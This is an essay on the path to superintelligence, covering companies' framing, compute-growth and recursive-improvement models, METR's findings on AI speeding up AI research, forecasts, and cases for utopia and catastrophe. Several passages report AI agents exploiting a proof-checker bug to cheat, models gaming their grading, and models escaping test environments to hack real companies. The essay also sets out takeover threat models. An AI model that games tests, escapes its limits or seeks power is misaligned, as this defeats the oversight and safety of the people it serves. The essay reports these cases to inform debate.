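Companies that took up the word "superintelligence" after OpenAI had made it familiar each added an adjective, such as "safe", "personal" or "humanist". Each adjective implies that other companies' superintelligence lacks that quality, and each suits the business of the company that chose it. Meta makes its money from consumers' attention, with $59.36 billion of advertising revenue in a single quarter according to PPC Land, and its superintelligence is for the home and the family. Microsoft sells to hospitals and large organisations, and Suleyman's best example is a diagnostic system. Wu's version needs a great deal of cloud computing, which his company sells. This doesn't make the visions insincere, since people often believe in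 what they sell, but they fit the companies' existing businesses so closely that the businesses probably shaped them.

The causes differ by company. The approach of AGI best explains the shift at OpenAI, which moved first and whose staff could see what the newest models did before anyone else. The contract explains Microsoft's timing. For the companies that followed, the need to attract researchers and sound different from OpenAI explains more than any discovery about the technology, although progress in 2024 and 2025 made talk of superintelligence believable.

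Nearly all of these companies can be criticised for not saying what would count as superintelligence, which makes it impossible to show that they have failed or made a false claim. Zuckerberg wrote a letter and then some 6,500 more words without giving a test for superintelligence. His examples include a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, which would be remarkable, and a baking assistant, which more or less exists already. His defenders could reply that a statement of purpose is not a technical specification, and that Good and Bostrom did not offer a measurable threshold either. That reply is reasonable as long as the statements only express hopes.

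A loose definition of superintelligence stops being reasonable once companies attach rules to the word. Meta's directors are to approve safety criteria for models on the way to superintelligence, and OpenAI wants rival laboratories to agree on how far a system's abilities may exceed people's. An inspector could enforce such a limit only by measuring that gap, and the companies have not agreed on how to measure it.

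## How would AI get from human level to superintelligence?

The fullest technical account of this step is *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and revised in November. They start from a trend in computing, describe four routes by which AI could pass human level, and list what might slow or block progress. The routes can run in parallel and reinforce each other. The researchers assume throughout that people will have made such systems safe enough to use, and they admit that this is a lot to assume.

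### Tenfold growth a year

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. A new method that trains the same model with a third of the computation makes every existing chip worth three. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors:

- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year.
- Spending: investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade.
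- Algorithms: reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third of the computation that it took a year earlier.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. Three years of growth at that rate give a factor of 1,000, and ten years give 10 billion.

The estimate assumes that all three trends continue, but spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. After ten years it would be more than 9,500 times higher, so an industry that spends even $15 billion a year today would be spending more than the whole world produces. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Whatever the best AI can do now would become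 cheap and common even if nobody built a better model, a result they call "Cognitive Industrialization."

Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent. If some of the best new algorithms work only in very large training runs, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too. The algorithmic factor is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of six, which would raise the product to 22.5.

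Effective compute is also only an input. Ten times as much might make AI ten times as capable in some sense, or it might add the same amount of capability as the previous tenfold increase did. Genewein and colleagues think the actual gain could fall anywhere between the two.

### Four routes past human level

Developers could keep scaling by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling produced most of the progress of the past decade, and performance has often improved predictably. Genewein and colleagues doubt that brute force alone is enough. A strong chess program examines only a tiny fraction of the possible games, and it wins because it has learned which moves are worth examining. But a company could also scale more crudely, without making any single model smarter, by running millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working much faster than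 a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how that could fall short of superintelligence. Their main uncertainty about scaling is whether developers can sustain it for long enough.

New algorithms are the second route. Today's large language models learn by predicting text, then receive further training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. After that, their parameters stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this approach won't reach even AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after deployment, better memory and more dependable decisions in changing surroundings. Hassabis similarly expects to need "one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, which he puts at around 2030 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*). Many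 researchers are working on these additions. A real change of paradigm, such as a new kind of hardware or a replacement for learning from text, would be much harder to predict because there is no past trend to extrapolate.

A third possibility is that superintelligence emerges from a group whose members are no more than human-level. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, because people work in parallel and specialise. Copies of an AI system can easily provide the parallel work, but it is an open question whether copies of the same model, given different instructions, also gain from diversity. AI groups would at least communicate better. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can only talk to so many others, while an AI chief executive could come close to talking to every employee. Larger groups still spend more of their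 effort on coordination, and some problems don't divide well, such as an argument in which each step depends on the one before.

The last route is recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three forms, each modelled on a way in which humans became more capable:

- **Genetic** improvement changes the design of the system: its code, its training methods and the chips it runs on. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model searches for better programs, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to working chip circuits. Human genes change slowly, but AI developers can rewrite a design in an afternoon.
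- **Memetic** improvement leaves the design alone and improves what the system has to learn from. AI writes proofs, tools, notes and worked solutions, and the next model trains on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way. It searched for good moves and then trained on the results, so that its next search began from better instincts.
- **Cooperative** improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists waste less effort, and the group can spend what it saves on further specialists. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow or hunt his own food.

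They think the cooperative form is weak so far because most specialisation in today's AI groups is superficial. The genetic and memetic forms are arguably already at work, though people are still involved. Full automation could lead to explosive growth, but it could also fizzle out quickly, and there is no precedent to judge by.

### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues call anything that slows progress from AGI to superintelligence a friction, and they suggest possible ways around each one. They list physical experiments under the abstraction barrier, but the problem affects research much more widely, so it has its own row here.

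| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data wall | Models outgrow the supply of good human text, which may run out this decade | AI-generated data, simulations, learning by interaction |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips, energy and sites can't grow fast enough; chips spend more of their time waiting for data from one another | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
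| Limits of the neural paradigm | Some faults, such as invented facts or open doors to malicious instructions, may come with the method | Extra components, or a new paradigm |
| Research gets harder | The easy discoveries go first | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may not be able to form new ones | Large groups of agents; learning from raw data |
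| Physical experiments | Chemical reactions, living things and factories keep their own pace | Better hypotheses, so that fewer experiments are necessary |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI-made tests, AI monitors, open-ended goals |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public anger or regulation lead governments to cap progress | Competition between companies and between states |

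The data wall has attracted the most public attention, but it looks like one of the easier obstacles to get around, at least in some fields. If a model can improve on its first answer to a problem by spending more computing time, the better answer becomes training data. This requires a way to tell which answer is better. Software can check who won a chess game or whether a formal proof is valid, but nobody has an equally quick test of a legal strategy or a theory of history.

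The data wall leads to a more serious problem, evaluation. A self-improving system is strongly optimised to pass whatever test its developers use, so it will exploit any flaw in that test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The experimenters concluded that these agents could have contained the cheating if they had had any power to punish it. Without a reliable test, a recursive loop might produce systems that improve at passing tests and at little else.

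The abstraction barrier is the most speculative item. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern language model, trained on as much text as today's models but only on science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Today's models inherited such concepts from people, who took centuries to form them and test them against the world. If forming new concepts requires such testing, the speed of experiments might limit progress towards superintelligence. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because no single human could have got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either.

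Purely digital research has a milder version of the same problem. An artificial researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for large training runs to finish and for factories to make better chips.

Deliberate slowdown is the only friction that people could choose. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible, particularly after a serious accident, but doubt that competing countries would keep to it.

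Overall, they judge with low confidence that AI will either level off before it reaches AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. For progress to stop exactly at human level, several of these frictions would have to become hard barriers at about the same point. They conclude that superintelligence within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", a much weaker claim than most of the companies' leaders make.

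### Why the dispute turns on returns to research

A simple growth model shows what separates a slow climb from an explosion. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = cA^p

Here c sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly existing capability contributes to further progress. In this example, A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. If p is exactly 1, the solution is A = e^(ct). Otherwise it is A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p)).

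| Years | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

When p is 0.5, capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. As in Solomonoff's model, the equation stops holding before capability becomes infinite, because something it leaves out, such as the supply of energy, limits growth.

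Two opposing effects determine p. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress, but research also gets harder, so each doubling of capability takes more work than the last. If the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, p is above 1 and progress accelerates. If the difficulty grows faster, p is below 1 and progress slows, even though AI is doing much of the work. People who agree that AI will automate AI research and that the research will get harder can therefore still disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down.

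They have had trouble settling the matter because after one year the three cases are within 14 per cent of each other (first row of the table), which is well inside the margin of error for measurements of AI progress.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there are no good reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level.

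Thorstad begins by arguing that hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A period of fast growth, he says, is no evidence that the growth will last. He gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model from 1960, population would become infinite in 2026 if it continued to grow hyperbolically. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

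Thorstad applies the same test to the philosophers who defended the idea. Chalmers argued that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom wrote that the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of progress, and gave reasons to expect a lot of effort and little difficulty. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's scenarios plausible, but thinks they only show that early improvements might be quick.

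His most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems being studied.

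Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. Chip makers needed four decades to increase their effort that much. But the comparison overstates their case, because each discovery makes further research harder, and faster progress brings that difficulty sooner.

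Comparing the two effects for each doubling is fairer. Chips doubled about 21 times over the period, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on those same chips, each doubling would have doubled the research they could do, far more than the 15 per cent increase needed. In the growth model, this corresponds to a p of about 1.8. Thorstad's example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided that research effort grows in step with the machines.

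His objection about bottlenecks applies to that condition, and I think it is stronger than the one about ideas. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work instantly, but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research could go at most ten times faster. Near that limit, further improvements in AI would hardly speed up research while the problems kept getting harder, so p would fall below 1. Thorstad's objection from physical constraints leads to the same conclusion, since energy, materials and the size of atoms set limits that intelligence can't remove. The curve would then be shaped like an S, steep for a while and then flat. Genewein and colleagues expect this too, and add that nobody knows where it would flatten.

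Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. This is a good reason not to equate effective compute with intelligence, but the result depends partly on the choice of scale. Every 400 extra points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

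Thorstad makes a good case against the singularity in the strict sense, but superintelligence doesn't require one. A laboratory that worked ten times faster for a few years before hitting a bottleneck would make progress that would have taken decades at its earlier pace. Even with p at 0.5, AI would eventually pass any fixed level.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

This argument had almost no data behind it until November 2026, when the non-profit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records. The assessment's one large weakness, which METR points out, is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

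METR's main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

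A doubled pace isn't yet an explosion, because it could be a single step up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and everything depends on that "if". The most useful reading of METR's result comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled these feedback loops. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links:

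1. Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. A doubled pace without such a shortage rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but the shortage could still come later, which he always thought more likely.
3. More effort produces better AI. Here he sees a small change in favour of faster progress.

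He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, and that an explosion afterwards has become moderately more likely but is "far from inevitable". That seems right, because the evidence is more about when AI will do the research than about what p will be once it does.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive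 self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements can both be true. If research is getting harder, AI might have to do more and more of the work just to keep progress steady. It would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it, which corresponds to p = 1 in the growth model. But the October report was based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than an interview until DeepMind publishes newer figures.

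Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation in training than outsiders had estimated. If so, the algorithmic factor in DeepMind's estimate matters most, and AI systems doing research could speed it up without waiting for new factories. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. His account therefore makes the data wall and the limits on spending look less severe, and makes Davidson's second link the most important one to monitor.

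### Longer tasks and their limits

METR also measures an AI system by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation it tried. It found the horizons themselves less certain, because a plausible error in the times humans need for the tasks could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

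Most of these tasks are software problems that a computer can mark. Models did worse when METR tried tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for acceleration across benchmarks, it also found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

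AI also looks less capable in work inside the companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. He found that the forecasts overstated the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about eighteen months, which wouldn't change the long-term picture much. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would matter more because it would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

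All this fits the evaluation problem. AI has improved fastest where a machine can check the answer. Much of AI research is code and experiments with measurable results, but some of it is deciding what is worth trying. If the measurable part is most of the job, the loop could run for a long time before judgement limits it. METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that judgement is still a constraint.

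### Can language models get there?

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argued in September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He wrote that "many, many key technical innovations" stand in the way and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details. He also pointed out that AI includes much more than language models, such as programs that predict how proteins fold or drive cars, which have little to do with them.

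Few specialists hold the position on scaling that Newport attacks. Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling up the basic recipe would not be enough, and the systems of 2026 already add much to it, including reinforcement learning and long periods of reasoning before they answer. Supporters of self-improvement also no longer avoid technical details. METR has measured how much AI speeds up research at one company, and DeepMind's researchers have listed the ways self-improvement could fail.

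The mathematics of 2026 is harder for Newport to explain. Two months after his essay, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Genewein and colleagues' examples from the same year include a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in a single batch. Anyone who thinks that systems built around language models can only rearrange what people already knew has to explain how they solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

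These results don't refute Newport's main claim. Mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check, so it shows what AI can do when the evaluation problem hardly arises. Genewein and colleagues themselves class recent automated proofs as mostly exploration within concepts people had already supplied. Superintelligence would have to do as well in medicine, engineering and politics, where no program can quickly verify an answer. Newport is right that nobody has a design for such a machine, but he doesn't explain why AI systems that can already do part of the research couldn't help find one.

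### The record of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

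This is good evidence that slower forecasts aren't necessarily safer, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Todd scored short-range predictions of quantities people already knew how to measure, such as revenue and test scores. Over longer periods, the believers have the worse record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky once forecast a singularity by 2021.

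Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also change a lot. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, changed its view within days of METR's report. As late as August, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would have an AI researcher good enough to replace its entire human research staff before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that to happen during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes. Their new date relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

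## What do those who expect a transformed world predict, and could intelligence deliver it?

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research do not establish what the resulting systems could do in hospitals, factories and governments. Some people expect such systems to end most disease within a decade of arriving. Others expect human extinction, and many think either could happen. All of them assume that enough intelligence, working fast enough, can change almost anything.

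### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed hopeful forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He imagines it as millions of copies of a Nobel-level system, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

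Amodei doesn't expect such a country to transform the world in days. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five things that it may lack or run up against:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
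- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and fears hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

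Only physical laws are absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

He claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. A tenfold increase would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

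CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because people know only in hindsight which oddity in bacteria was worth studying. A million tireless researchers would investigate far more oddities, but most would lead nowhere, and many would take laboratory time to rule out. Amodei allows for some of this. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and rarely work at the first attempt.

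| Prediction | Amodei's reasoning | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Vaccines and drugs already beat many infections in the twentieth century | Poor countries need access too |
| Cancer cases and deaths down by 95 per cent or more | Death rates already fall about 2 per cent a year | The trend alone falls short of this |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Better measurement should reveal the cause | Existing damage may be permanent |
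| Cures for most mental illness | New drugs, genetics, brain measurement and AI coaching | Some conditions may lie in the brain's structure |
| A lifespan of about 150 years | Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century | Most of that gain came from saving children |

If cancer death rates keep falling by 2 per cent a year, after a century they will be at 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, of their starting level, which is an 87 per cent reduction. The 95 per cent reduction Amodei forecasts would take almost 150 years at that rate. Compressing a century of the existing trend would therefore not be enough to reach it, although a new kind of treatment could make up the difference.

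The lifespan forecast has less evidence behind it. Saving children from diphtheria greatly raises average life expectancy but doesn't slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges that the methods would have to be different, and points out that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. That makes slower ageing in people plausible, but it doesn't support his claim that a human lifespan of 150 is "on trend".

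### Merged minds and a solved world

Ray Kurzweil expects a much larger change. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he places the Singularity in the mid-2040s and describes it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. People would become part of the superintelligence instead of competing with it. Later, intelligence would spread from Earth and rearrange matter across the universe so that it computes as well as possible.

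Kurzweil answers the objection that all fast growth levels off by arguing that a new technology takes over when an old one flattens. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but the next curve is steeper, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Computing fits this pattern well, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes and microchips replaced separate transistors. Air travel doesn't fit it, because airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde left service without a successor. Whether a new technology arrives in time to sustain growth depends on physics, money and demand as well as on the pattern of earlier curves.

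Amodei deliberately avoids this kind of vision. He thinks copying a human mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within the five to ten years his predictions cover.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if everything went right. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology has gone about as far as it can and machines do every job better than people. Losing paid work is the milder part of the problem, because people could still fill their days with leisure. But much leisure also has a practical purpose. If a pill gave all the benefits of exercise, people would have less reason to go to the gym, and if a machine were better at bringing up children, parents might wonder what their own efforts were for.

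Bostrom suggests that pleasure, rich experiences and activities people enjoy for their own sake could still make such a life good. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, or keep up traditions and relationships in which a machine can't take their place. Chess offers some support for the idea of artificial goals, since people still play it with passion decades after computers became unbeatable. But chess players also have jobs, families and worries outside the game, and nobody knows how well artificial goals would satisfy people who had no other goals.

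### The case for catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for catastrophe in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called "self-explanatorily titled". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers.
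2. Training a system to behave in a certain way doesn't reliably give it the matching goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
3. A system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks has to act as if it wants things, and to get past whatever stands in its way.
4. Hardly any set of wants that arises in this way is best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. People use energy and materials, and might build a rival machine.
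5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even if nobody can say how. A novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win.
6. Engineers normally learn from their failures. After this failure nobody would be left to learn.

They conclude that governments everywhere should stop the development of superintelligence.

In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page sequel to his hopeful essay, this time about the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared. The country might have hostile aims, obey terrorists, or help a dictator or a company seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could put many people out of work or change the world too fast for societies to stay stable.

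He rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable. The usual argument, he says, is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that learns to achieve many goals will also learn to seek power. He objects that this is "a vague conceptual argument" treated as proof, and that it assumes a machine that pursues only one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among them.

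This is a good reply to the older argument, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't require the machine to have a single goal. A tangle of strange wants would be enough. Amodei's evidence matters for step 4. If models take their motives from human writing, those motives are not a random sample of everything a mind could want, and some of them may leave plenty of room for people. But humanlike motives don't guarantee safety, as history shows. Amodei worries that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals. He thinks the risk is real but the odds of overcoming it are good.

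### Warnings from inside the field

In September 2026 several people at Anthropic publicly voiced their worries about AI. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He added that current models pose relatively little risk, and that he worried instead about recursive self-improvement coming sooner than expected, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon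 Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers carry on despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. By his account, developers can nudge AI towards better behaviour but have no way to align it robustly. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is for each generation of AI to become good enough at alignment to train the next one better than people could.

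Two months later Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures, scheduled for 9–11 November in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one person fighting the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

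Christiano's warning reflects a change of mind. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to end up safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The same report quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, calling a 10 per cent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

These figures are judgements, not measurements, made by people who know the technology well and also know one another's opinions. Such estimates go back at least to 2022. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a survey from that year in which machine-learning researchers typically gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer rose to 10 per cent when the question mentioned loss of control. Coxon gave up his job to make his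 warning, which fits poorly with some critics' view that such warnings are marketing.

The firmest evidence on Marks's list is that models from more than one developer recently broke out of secure test environments and hacked into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. This supports the early steps of the case for catastrophe, because the systems got past limits people had set, but it doesn't show that they want power for its own sake.

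Good behaviour by today's models is also limited evidence about future ones. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but expresses great worry about later ones. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can check what the models do.

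### What the hopeful and the fearful share

| Premise | In the hopeful version | In the catastrophic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines far more capable than people are possible, perhaps soon | Yes | Yes |
| AI will speed up its own improvement | Progress comes sooner | People lose control sooner |
| Intelligence gives power over the physical world | Cures and cheap energy | Weapons, and control of industry |
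| AI will act for long periods without supervision | It runs experiments | It pursues aims of its own |
| Developers can make AI want what people want | Yes, with enough care | Not in time |

The two camps differ only in the last row. Amodei defines powerful AI in almost the same words in his hopeful essay and his fearful one. Newport complains that people at these companies expect superintelligence to "either heal the world or destroy it", which is a fair description of their shared premises.

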